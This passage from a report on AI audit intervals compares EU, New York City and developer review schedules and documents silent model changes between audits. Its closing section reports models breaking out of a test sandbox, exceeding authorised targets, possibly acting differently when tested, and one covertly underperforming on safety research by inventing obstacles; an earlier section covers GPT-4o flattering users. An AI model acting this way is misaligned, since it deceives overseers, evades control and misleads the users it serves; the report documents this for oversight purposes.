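| EU code of practice | developers of the most capable models, if they sign | the model's capabilities and training compute | model report every 6 months, safety framework every 12 | the developer, often with outside evaluators |
| New York City Local Law 144 | employers that use automated hiring tools | one group for all tools | 1 year | an independent auditor |
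| Anthropic's policy | its own models | capabilities | risk report every 3 to 6 months | Anthropic, sometimes with outside reviewers |
| OpenAI's policy | its own models | capabilities | before each new stage of use | OpenAI |
| Google DeepMind's policy | its own models | capabilities | no fixed number of months | Google DeepMind |

### The European Union

The AI Act requires audits only for "high-risk" systems. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a system can enter that class. Some systems are high-risk because they are part of a product, such as a medical device, that already needs an outside safety assessment under EU law. Others are high-risk because they have a use listed in Annex III of the Act, such as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education or employment. The European Commission expected the vast majority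 of AI systems to fall outside the high-risk class, where no assessment is required.

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. In the stricter version, a notified body, which is an organisation approved by a national authority, examines the provider's quality management and the system's technical documentation, and issues a certificate if both meet the requirements. According to the European Commission's summary, *Article 44*, a certificate lasts up to five years for regulated products and up to four for the uses in Annex III. The notified body can suspend or withdraw it sooner if the system stops meeting the requirements. The full text, in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 44 Certificates*, allows extensions of the same length, each after a new assessment.

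The notified body must also audit the provider's quality management between certificates. *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring* (Mökander, Axente and colleagues, 2021) quotes this duty from the Commission's first proposal, which said the notified body "shall carry out periodic audits". The adopted Act keeps that sentence and still doesn't define "periodic". By contrast, the EU's 2017 Medical Devices Regulation requires notified bodies to audit a manufacturer's certified quality system at least once every 12 months.

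Few of the uses in Annex III will ever get such a visit. Only biometric systems can require a notified body, and even their providers may assess themselves if they fully apply official standards. For every other use on the list, the provider does the assessment alone. A guide by Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), reproduces the three steps: the provider verifies its own quality management system, compares the technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and confirms that the design process and the plan for monitoring the system after sale match the documentation. This procedure produces no certificate that could expire, and the provider has to repeat it only after a change that meets the legal test for a "substantial modification".

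The disability-benefits system in the first section, which would be audited every year under a simple risk-based schedule, falls into this group. Under the AI Act, its provider would have to keep monitoring it, but no outside examination would be scheduled. The Commission can move such systems to the stricter procedure. In deciding, it must consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. Eye programmes face the same trade-off between risk and workload.

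Nobody can yet say how well providers comply, because the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems have not begun. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, *The National Law Review*, 2026).

The code of practice for general-purpose AI has much shorter intervals. The Commission published it in July 2025 as a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet the Act's duties for such models, and its safety chapter applies to the most capable ones. Signatories, which include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, promise to send the EU's AI Office an updated report on their leading models at least every six months, with some exceptions. They also promise to review their overall safety framework every 12 months, or earlier if they have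 reason to think it no longer works. Developers write the reports themselves and send them to the AI Office, not the public, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has missed a deadline.

### New York City's yearly audit

New York City's Local Law 144 is the closest existing rule to a yearly eye examination. An employer may not use an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023, with penalties of up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones.

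The audit is a short calculation. The auditor works out the share of applicants the tool selects from each sex and each racial or ethnic group, then divides each share by that of the most-selected group to get an impact ratio. If a tool selects 20% of men and 15% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. American employment practice treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a poor ratio and keep using the tool.

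For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. They found audit reports from 18 employers, fewer than 5%, and notices to candidates from 13.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law, which covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement and lets each employer decide whether its own tool does so. An employer with no published report may have no such tool, may have one but consider it exempt, or may be ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues called this "null compliance", because outsiders cannot tell these cases apart. Nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8, possibly because employers with lower ratios decided that the law did not apply to them.

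In December 2025, the Office of the New York State Comptroller published a harsher assessment, *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, which audited the city department responsible for enforcing the law. The department had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. The department relied mainly on public complaints and had received two in two years. When the auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, operators misrouted three-quarters of them.

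The law's vagueness may explain why. For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners who work under the law. They concluded that its central terms were too vague, including which tools it covers and who counts as an independent auditor. Auditors, software vendors and employers had decided for themselves what the terms meant.

England's eye-screening programme, by contrast, keeps a list of people with diabetes, writes to each of them and tracks who has not come. New York City has no register of hiring tools, so it does not know whom to remind and cannot easily check which tools are due for their yearly audit.

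### The deadlines that developers set themselves

Anthropic promises the most frequent reports of the three developers. Anthropic (2026) describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as a "voluntary framework" for reducing catastrophic risks from its models. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, introduced risk reports every three to six months. In each report, the company explains what its models can do, how they might cause a catastrophe and why it considers the risk acceptable. The first report appeared in February and the second on 14 August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Anthropic has therefore kept its promise so far, though the interval was at the long end of the range.

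Regular reports have not prevented long delays in finding faults. According to a security blog's reading of the second report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. The company then revised its assessment of chemical and biological risks for the worse. The blog describes the change as retroactive, which suggests that the February report had missed the gap. A reliable check every six months would find such a fault after three months on average and six at most.

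The standards also changed between the two reports. The contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) list new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons, along with changes to the reports' coverage dates. An ophthalmologist can compare this year's eye pressure with last year's because both are measured in the same unit. When two successive risk reports reach different verdicts, readers first have to work out whether the difference comes from the models or the thresholds.

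In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI said that a model needs a review before moving from research to use by staff, and another before release. These reviews are like the first eye examination for someone with type 2 diabetes, which takes place at diagnosis. They ensure that a new model gets checked at the start, but they don't set a date for the next check.

Google DeepMind's approach comes closest to the reasoning behind an eye-examination interval. In the first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in May 2024, the company aimed to test models again after every sixfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms, and after every three months of further training. The February 2025 version replaced these numbers with an alert threshold. A model whose test score crosses the threshold might reach a dangerous level of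 capability before the next round of tests. If progress speeds up, the company can test more often or lower the threshold. Eye programmes similarly examine people with moderate retinopathy more often. Google DeepMind did not publish the rate of progress or the acceptable risk it used, so outsiders cannot check its safety margin.

### What internal auditors recommend

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed proposal for audit intervals at AI companies. An internal audit department examines its own organisation but reports to the board, which gives it some independence from the managers whose work it checks. Banks and listed companies have had such departments for decades. The EU code of practice gives AI developers a reason to consider one, because signatories must assign someone to assess their risk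 management and report the results to the board.

In other industries, internal auditors usually review high-risk areas every year, moderate-risk areas every 12 to 24 months and low-risk areas every 24 to 36 months. These intervals are customary, but the Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international association, does not prescribe any and leaves each organisation to weigh its own risks and resources.

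Gomez and colleagues distinguish planning frequency, which is how often auditors reconsider which areas deserve attention, from execution frequency, which is how often they examine a given area. The Institute requires a new risk assessment at least once a year and recommends reviewing the plan at least every quarter. An ophthalmologist does both jobs in one visit, but internal auditors can do them separately. For example, they can move a system into a higher risk group in March because of news from elsewhere, without having examined it since the previous summer.

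In August 2025, Anthropic reported that humans were still closely directing the cyberattacks that criminals carried out with its model. Three months later, it disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI had done 80–90% of the work. An audit plan that a board approved that summer would, by autumn, have ranked the risk of mostly AI-run attacks too low.

For execution, Gomez and colleagues compare four options.

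| Option | Where it fits best | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly audits | governance and stable technical controls | findings may be out of date months before the next audit |
| Audits every three or six months | models, fast-changing controls, and areas with a recent serious incident | heavy demands on auditors and on the staff they question |
| Unscheduled reviews | sudden problems outside the plan | limited depth, and disruption at a bad moment |
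| Continuous auditing | technical controls that software can check automatically | high initial cost, specialist skills and sensitive data to protect |

Yearly audits are the baseline, but Gomez and colleagues doubt they are enough for the fastest-changing parts of an AI company. Leading developers were releasing a major model about every 110 days, so yearly audits would miss two or three releases in between. Companies also reorganise as they grow, and new departments may not follow the procedures the auditors approved.

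Quarterly audits are rare even in dangerous industries, mainly because of the work involved. A full audit takes several weeks of preparation, interviews and writing. Even the rapid review that Gomez and colleagues suggest for sudden problems takes six to eight weeks. At that length, quarterly audits would keep a safety team under audit for about half the year or more. The people answering the auditors' questions would often be those responsible for keeping the system safe.

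Continuous auditing avoids much of this burden because software collects the evidence. But someone has to audit the software, and Gomez and colleagues cite earlier research that warned of an "infinite regress" of tools checking tools.

#### Which findings go out of date first?

Gomez and colleagues base their recommendations partly on how long a finding stays true. They divide audits into three levels. A model-level audit might test whether a model helps people make weapons. A system-level audit examines the controls around the model, such as who has access to the weights and whether the company would notice misuse. A governance-level audit examines decision-making, such as whether the board can stop a release.

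They rate the decay of findings as high for models, medium for systems and low for governance. They reason that people keep inventing new ways to get around a model's restrictions, so a test it passed in spring may mean little by autumn. Access controls and activity logs change more slowly, usually when somebody decides to change them, and boards and committees change least. Audits are most expensive for models, less expensive for systems and cheapest for governance.

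Governance audits stay valid longest, but they can also miss the most. Before its 2017 data breach, the American credit-reporting company Equifax had policies and risk registers on paper but left known weaknesses in its software unrepaired, which attackers then exploited. A governance audit could have approved the documents and missed the weaknesses. Gomez and colleagues therefore favour combining the three levels of audit, so that evidence from one can expose a failure in another.

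The ranking is a judgement, since Gomez and colleagues did not re-examine any company to see which findings still held. Auditors could test it by repeating the same checks after three, six and 12 months and recording what share of the original findings still held, much as the Scottish programme recorded how many healthy retinas had become diseased. The results would give a rate of decay for each level, which auditors could use to set the interval between audits.

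Anthropic's recent policy changes suggest that governance can move fast too. The company's safety policy went from version 3.0 in February 2026 to *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) in July, less than five months later. Some of the changes altered who decides what. According to Anthropic, version 3.2 authorised its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, to request outside reviews of risk reports. A governance audit from early March would have described an arrangement that no longer existed in May. One company in a busy year isn't enough to overturn the ranking, but a schedule with three years between governance audits would rely heavily on the assumption that little had changed in the meantime.

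### Likelihood and severity

Eye doctors assign patients to risk groups by age and diabetes, which predict how soon a patient is likely to develop disease, whereas the AI Act's risk classes are based mostly on how much damage a system could do if it failed.

The Act defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity, but its classification rules contain little about probability. Mökander and colleagues summarised the factors in the 2021 proposal as a system's intended purpose, how widely people are likely to use it and its potential for harm. Under the Act, the Commission also considers past harm when deciding whether to add a use to the high-risk list. That evidence concerns a whole category of use, so two hiring tools are in the same class even if one has worked reliably for years and the other has failed every month.

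Jacobs and colleagues argue that the Act borrows its classification of AI inside regulated products from older product laws and therefore neglects the risks specific to AI. A lift, for instance, is a dangerous product because the cabin could fall. That is a good reason to inspect lifts, but regulators can't infer from it how often a lift's control software will make a mistake.

Setting an audit interval requires estimates of both the severity and the likelihood of harm. In the formula for eye examinations, the longest acceptable interval is roughly the acceptable risk divided by the yearly hazard, *r*/*h*. The acceptable risk *r* depends on severity, because people will accept only a small chance of a terrible outcome, while *h* measures likelihood. Eye programmes can use the same *r* for all patients and concentrate on estimating *h*, because the worst outcome hardly differs between patients.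 AI regulators have ranked systems by how small *r* should be, but they have no estimate of *h*, so they cannot calculate an interval this way.

The cost-based rule from the previous section leads to the same conclusion. If an audit costs *a* and a year of an undetected fault costs *b*, the cheapest interval is √(2*a*/*bh*). The figures below are invented and all use an audit cost of €50,000.

| System | Cost of a year with an undetected fault | Hazard per year | Best interval |
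|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits system A | €10 million | 0.01 | 1 year |
| Shopping assistant | €500,000 | 0.2 | 1 year |
| Benefits system B | €10 million | 0.16 | 3 months |

A fault in benefits system A would do 20 times as much damage as one in the shopping assistant but is 20 times less likely, so the two systems need the same audit interval. Benefits system B is in the same legal class as A, and a fault in it would do the same damage, but it is 16 times as likely to go wrong and so needs an audit four times as often. A regulator who knew only the severity of faults would give A and B the same audit date and the shopping assistant none.

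Severity is still a sensible basis for deciding which systems need auditing at all, and legislators can judge it in advance without statistics. But the right interval between audits also depends on how likely faults are, and estimating that requires records of faults in many similar systems. Until those records exist, anyone who sets an interval from a system's legal class alone is guessing at the likelihood.

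### The delay before a finding appears

Eye patients usually get their results soon after the examination, but outside findings about AI systems can take months to appear. This has happened with the work of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models.

Anthropic's second risk report described its models as they were on 15 July 2026, when the most capable was an internal one called Model 2. The company rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend, as "low", up from "very low" in February. METR published its assessment of the "low" rating on 20 October. By then the evidence was 97 days old, and Anthropic had released another model, Claude Opus 5.

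| Assessment | Date of the systems examined | Publication | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own risk report | 15 July 2026 | 14 August | 30 days |
| METR's review of the misalignment section | 15 July 2026 | 20 October | 97 days |
| METR's review of the section on automated research | 15 July 2026 | 5 November | 113 days |
| METR's pilot study of four developers | 16 February to 16 March 2026 | 19 May | 64 days from the end of the period |

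The October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was fairly light. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that the assessment's methods would have detected a higher risk, which in screening terms means they were unsure of the test's sensitivity.

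Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and they gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or training. This also limits how long their conclusion can last, because it becomes weaker as models become more capable, which developers are constantly working toward. A conclusion based on good safeguards might carry over to the next model if the safeguards stay in place.

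In METR's November review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. However, they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. An early warning should give people time to prepare, but the public learned of this one 113 days after the date it referred to.

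Earlier reviews had similar delays. METR's (2026) *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published on 8 May, concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated R&D was very low. The review covered Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, but Anthropic had already announced a stronger one, Claude Mythos Preview, in April. The pilot study, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, examined AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over a single month and appeared about two months after that month ended.

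These delays lengthen the time a fault can go undetected. If a system is assessed every six months and the outside review takes another 97 days, the public learns of a fault a little over six months after it appears on average, and more than nine months after in the worst case. The developer may know much sooner, since it runs its own tests and sees the review before publication. The delay matters most to regulators, customers and anyone else who relies on the published finding.

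Giving auditors closer access can make their assessments more current. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR staff would get access similar to that of employees. The following month, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) described the company as it had been only weeks earlier. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors, so readers had to take more of the assessment on METR's word.

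## How do AI systems change between audits?

An AI system can change in seven ways between audits, and its model's version number reflects at most one of them. Five are updates to the system's weights, instructions, tools, safeguards and serving software. The other two happen outside the system, when users ask it different questions or when outsiders learn how to make it do more.

Customers' software usually sends requests to a model and receives its answers through an application programming interface (API). Each request includes the model's name, which contains the version number. Some names, such as gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, also contain a date and should always refer to the same weights. Others are aliases, which the provider can reassign to a newer model.

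| What changes | Who knows | How fast it acts | Visible in the model's version number? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | the provider, and customers if it tells them | at once, or over a day or two | usually with a dated name, not with an alias |
| Instructions and settings | whoever edits them | at once | no |
| Tools and permissions | whoever connects them | at once | no |
| Safeguards | the provider, and users whose requests it starts to block | at once | rarely |
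| Serving software | the engineers who run it, if they notice the effect | at once, sometimes for only a few requests | no |
| Inputs and users | often nobody at first | over months, or overnight if a law changes | no |
| Outsiders' skill | whoever finds a new technique | as fast as the technique spreads | no |

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) uses three broader categories: changes to the model, changes to the system around it (such as its instructions and filters), and differences between a company's chatbot and its API. Abraham and Bucknall point out that current AI rules concentrate on the model, although many changes happen elsewhere.

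### New weights under an old name

Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that offer their own models through an API. All nine gave their models dated or otherwise versioned names, but only two published a list showing which version each alias currently pointed to. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, kept the name deepseek-chat through ten releases in 19 months. Seven of the companies also ran a public chatbot, and none of the seven disclosed which dated version it used. A regulator who tests one of these chatbots therefore can't assume that a bank's assistant built on the same company's API uses the same model.

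Even when an auditor requests a specific version of a model, a different version may answer. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, reports that Google began redirecting requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash on 8 October 2026, 56 days after releasing the older model. Google recorded the change in its public list of changes, but nothing in the answers showed it.

Outside evaluators may also see a different version from the one customers get. METR (2026) recorded its observations about an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September, 47 days before Anthropic released the model.

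OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to the weights of GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. The company began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI knew it had a problem, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. Someone who tested GPT-4o in ChatGPT on Saturday, early on Monday and on Wednesday would have tested three different systems with the same name.

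The update had passed OpenAI's usual checks. It did well on prepared tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and went ahead. It didn't announce the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. OpenAI rewards a model for good answers during training, and for this update it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

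### Instructions and settings

Claude Code, Anthropic's assistant for programmers, got worse in three ways in the spring of 2026 without any change to the model's weights. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company lowered the default "effort" setting, which controls how long the model reasons before it answers, on 4 March. Users found the assistant less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the decision on 7 April.

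On 26 March, Anthropic released a change that was meant to clear the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour away. Because of a bug, the software cleared it at every turn for the rest of the session, so the assistant repeatedly lost its record of why it had made earlier edits. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April. On 16 April, it added a line to the system prompt that limited final responses to 100 words unless a task needed more. The assistant's coding got worse, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

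Anthropic tested the word limit for several weeks and saw no decline. It then ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from the prompt to see what each line did, and one of those tests showed a 3% drop from the word limit.

Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March but at first struggled to distinguish them from normal variation in user feedback. The three faults affected different users at different times, and two unrelated experiments made the reasoning bug hard to reproduce. InfoQ (2026) adds that staff were using different builds of the program from customers. Meanwhile, Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that the assistant had shifted from researching problems before editing to editing first. Anthropic's account does not confirm all of Laurenzo's analysis, but the symptoms they describe largely match.

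None of the three faults affected the API. An auditor who tested the same models through the API would have found nothing wrong while programmers using Claude Code were getting worse results.

Sometimes the provider's managers don't know about a change. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) mentions three incidents in 2025 in which Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, ran with an altered system prompt. Its developer, xAI, blamed two of them on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

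Well-meant instructions can also increase bias. Facchini cites an experiment in which telling a model to ignore content related to discrimination widened a racial gap in its answers. A bank that added such an instruction after a bias audit might reasonably think it had made the system fairer.

### Tools, permissions and safeguards

Anthropic sells the same model under two names, and the name indicates which safeguards apply. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable, which is open to all users, has strong filters against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations with a suitable purpose can apply for Mythos, which Gangwar's *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (2026) describes as the version without those safeguards.

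Anthropic promises that a fixed model name will keep the same weights, but the promise excludes safety filters, default settings and the servers that run the model. For example, Facchini found that on 1 July 2026 Anthropic brought back an earlier model, Fable 5, which had been unavailable since 12 June, with unchanged weights and a new safety filter. Filters can also depend on the seller. Abraham and Bucknall note that Microsoft's Azure service filters content by default when it runs OpenAI's models, while OpenAI's own API lacks that filter.

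Permissions determine who can use a system and what it may do for them. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced that more users would benefit from the model's security work. The company considered it much safer to give people a specific output, such as a repair for a software flaw, than to give them direct access to the model. After such a change, an audit that assumed the system served only a few trusted customers would need revising, even though the model was the same.

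Customers often connect tools themselves. If the bank in the first section lets its mortgage assistant transfer money, the model's supplier may see only that the bank's requests now describe one more tool. The bank then knows what changed and the supplier knows how the model tends to behave, but neither necessarily knows both.

### Faults in the serving software

Serving software can alter a model's answers even when everything else stays the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three bugs that made Claude worse in August and September 2025. One bug, which began on 5 August, sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers meant for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change to how the servers shared their work increased that share, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.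 Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September.

Two more bugs appeared on 25 and 26 August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The other began when engineers, as part of a repair, removed an old workaround that they thought they no longer needed. This exposed a hidden fault in how the software picked the next word, which sometimes made it drop the most probable word.

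Anthropic's tests did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers well from a single mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, and the symptoms varied by platform. On Google's cloud service, the routing error affected fewer than 0.0004% of requests, so an auditor who sent 1,000 requests through that service would have had less than a 1% chance of seeing it.

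| Fault | Began | Fixed or reversed | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery in GPT-4o | 24 April 2025 | 28–29 April | about 5 days |
| Claude requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 days |
| Stray characters in Claude's answers | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 days |
| Faulty word choice in Claude Haiku 3.5 | 25–26 August 2025 | 4 September | 9–10 days |
| Lower default effort in Claude Code | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 days |
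| Lost reasoning in Claude Code | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 days |
| Word limit in Claude Code | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 days |

OpenAI recognised its problem within three days. Anthropic opened its 2025 investigation only in late August, about three weeks after the routing error began. A yearly audit on a random date would have had a 9% chance of falling during even the longest of these faults.

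All seven were faults that users could notice and complain about. When a filter stops blocking dangerous requests, the people who benefit have no reason to report it. That may help explain why the gap in Anthropic's classifiers, described in the previous section, lasted eleven months. The companies' published accounts probably make detection look faster than it is, because they can't include faults that nobody has noticed.

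### New users, new questions and new tricks

The way people use a system can change even when the provider doesn't alter it. After the flattery incident, OpenAI acknowledged that people were using ChatGPT for personal advice more than they had a year earlier. Flattery does more harm to someone deciding whether to leave a marriage than to someone choosing a font. An audit designed around the older uses could rate the model well without testing the conversations where mistakes matter most.

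Facchini's experiment gives some idea of how much the inputs matter. Six models decided how much to invest in start-ups, and each tended to favour founders from elite universities. For five of the models, this preference was between 1.6 and 2.7 times as strong for one type of business as for another. The sixth, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed no such preference when judging one type. An investment fund that moved from education software into health care could therefore get a different bias from the same system. However, the models judged the businesses in a fixed order, so changes over time could explain part of the difference.

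Drift of this kind rarely causes an error message because the system keeps returning answers that look normal, so software that only counts errors won't detect it. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) puts such drift in the same class of failure as unannounced provider updates and estimates that operators take between 24 hours and several weeks to detect failures in this class.

Outsiders can also become better at using abilities that a model already has. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* suggests that Claude Mythos, used without special help, is probably weakest at finding flaws in unusual technology such as older embedded systems, the computers built into other equipment. An attacker who knows such systems well could still use the model's reasoning to find those flaws. Auditors without that knowledge may conclude that the model can't find flaws that it could help an expert find.

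An attacker may be the only person who knows a new technique until somebody publishes it or investigates an attack. From then on, thousands of people can try it on a system whose version number hasn't changed.

### How often do models change without notice?

Researchers have looked for unannounced changes by asking models the same questions repeatedly. An early study, from 2023, found large differences between the March and June versions of both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Later studies cover far more services and test them much more often.

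The largest study, by Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, tracked 189 endpoints from 10 providers. An endpoint is one model as offered by one provider, so the same model can have several. Every hour for more than four months, the researchers sent each endpoint the single letter "x" to check the probabilities behind its answer. Before choosing the first piece of an answer, a model assigns a probability to each option, and some APIs return the highest of these. A small change to the model's weights usually shifts these probabilities slightly, even if the answer stays the same.

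The probabilities also fluctuate even when nothing has changed, partly because servers process several users' requests together. The researchers therefore compared each day's average with the next and counted a change only when the difference was far outside the endpoint's normal range. They found 37 suspected changes in 42.8 endpoint-years of observation, or 0.86 per endpoint per year.

| Provider | Changes per endpoint per year | Suspected changes | Endpoint-years observed | Endpoints |
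|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 2.2 | 9 | 4.1 | 14 |
| Lambda | 1.9 | 6 | 3.2 | 18 |
| Nebius | 0.9 | 7 | 8.2 | 36 |
| Chutes | 0.8 | 11 | 13.0 | 71 |
| xAI | 0.4 | 1 | 2.8 | 14 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 0 | 6.9 | 19 |

The table leaves out four providers with fewer than ten endpoints each. OpenAI's zero is encouraging, but over only 6.9 endpoint-years it is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4 changes a year. When Chauvin and colleagues asked providers about some of the earlier changes, Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, and Nebius added that it made changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. The method works only where an API returns probabilities, which was true of 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on one large marketplace.

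A second method needs only the model's answers. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) searched for prompts that make a model almost equally likely to start its answer with either of two words. Even a tiny change to the weights can then make the model choose the same word every time. The researchers checked 53 inexpensive endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Public records confirmed one of them: the hosting company Together AI had redirected requests for a small model from the developer Mistral to an entirely different model twice its size.

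Eight changes in 23 days correspond to about 2.4 per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the larger study. With so few events, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 5. Neither method shows whether a change made the model more dangerous, safer or merely different, and a provider might change an endpoint several times without harming anyone.

#### Do the changes matter to an audit?

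Facchini repeated a bias audit to see whether the results would change. In September 2025 and again a year later, GPT-4.1 read the same start-up pitch 5,400 times and decided how much to invest, while the founder's name and university varied. Both rounds used the same prompts and the same dated snapshot of the model. On average, it gave founders from elite universities €16,950 more than others in the first round and €12,966 more in the second. A preference for founders with French names had disappeared by the second round.

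Taken together, the nine effects in the audit changed more than chance could easily explain (p = 0.005), although no single change passed the strictest statistical test. Another round five weeks later gave almost the same results as the second, which makes random variation a less likely explanation. The main weakness is that the first round did not record which model the API reported using. OpenAI says that it changes its server configuration a few times a year and that this can affect a model's output, but it has not confirmed that this happened here.

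Claude Fable 5.1 changed faster. In September 2026 it gave elite graduates €36,709 more than other founders. Five weeks later the gap had grown by €34,421, although the model's name had not changed.

Smaller studies have found similar changes. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes an experiment in which a date-stamped version of GPT-4o judged the work of other AI agents. In May 2026, its judgements influenced the agents' preferences in a consistent way. In June, the effect was zero in all eight repetitions. The paper attributes the change to an unannounced update, but only by elimination, because its other checks found no difference.

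A single average can completely hide a change in an AI system. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a model that kept the same name while one part of a bias halved and a related part did not change. The model had also begun to reason before every answer, up from 59% of the time in June.

Some apparent changes are probably noise. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes code from Claude Sonnet 4 that passed every test one day and failed one the next, and suggests that a change in the servers may be the cause. But models can give different answers to the same question, so one failure is weak evidence. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that in the 2023 study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the same versions gave inconsistent answers 2.8% and 7.0% of the time. Auditors need to measure this background variation before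 they can say that a system has changed.

### Newer versions can be better or worse

An announced new version can behave very differently from an earlier one, and sometimes worse.

| Test | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Used credentials or files from outside a test sandbox | Claude Mythos 5: 39% of scenarios | Claude Mythos 5.2: 3.1% |
| Went beyond the authorised target when a task was difficult or impossible | GPT-5.6 Sol: 48% of cases | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |
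| Did worse on coding tasks presented as safety research | GPT-5.6 Sol: essentially no gap | GPT-6 Astra: completed about 10% of the graded items, against 16% when presented as capabilities research |
| Funded elite graduates more often than others | DeepSeek-V3.1: by 7 percentage points | DeepSeek-V4-Pro: by 33 points |

The sandbox figures come from Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). A sandbox is a closed environment for testing software, and Anthropic had deliberately weakened this one to see whether the model would take advantage. The improvement is large, but Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion that it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, so some of the improvement may reflect caution during tests. METR also considered the model substantially more capable than Fable 5.1 on tasks with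 checkable answers, so its remaining failures could have more serious consequences.

GPT-6 Astra improved in one respect and got worse in another. OpenAI's page introducing the model reported that the rate of going beyond the authorised target had fallen from 48% to 0%. In November 2026, the company's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* reported that the same model did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. OpenAI linked the drop to the model's ethical doubts about the work but did not find the exact cause. A customer who read only the first result before replacing GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra would have expected a generally safer system.

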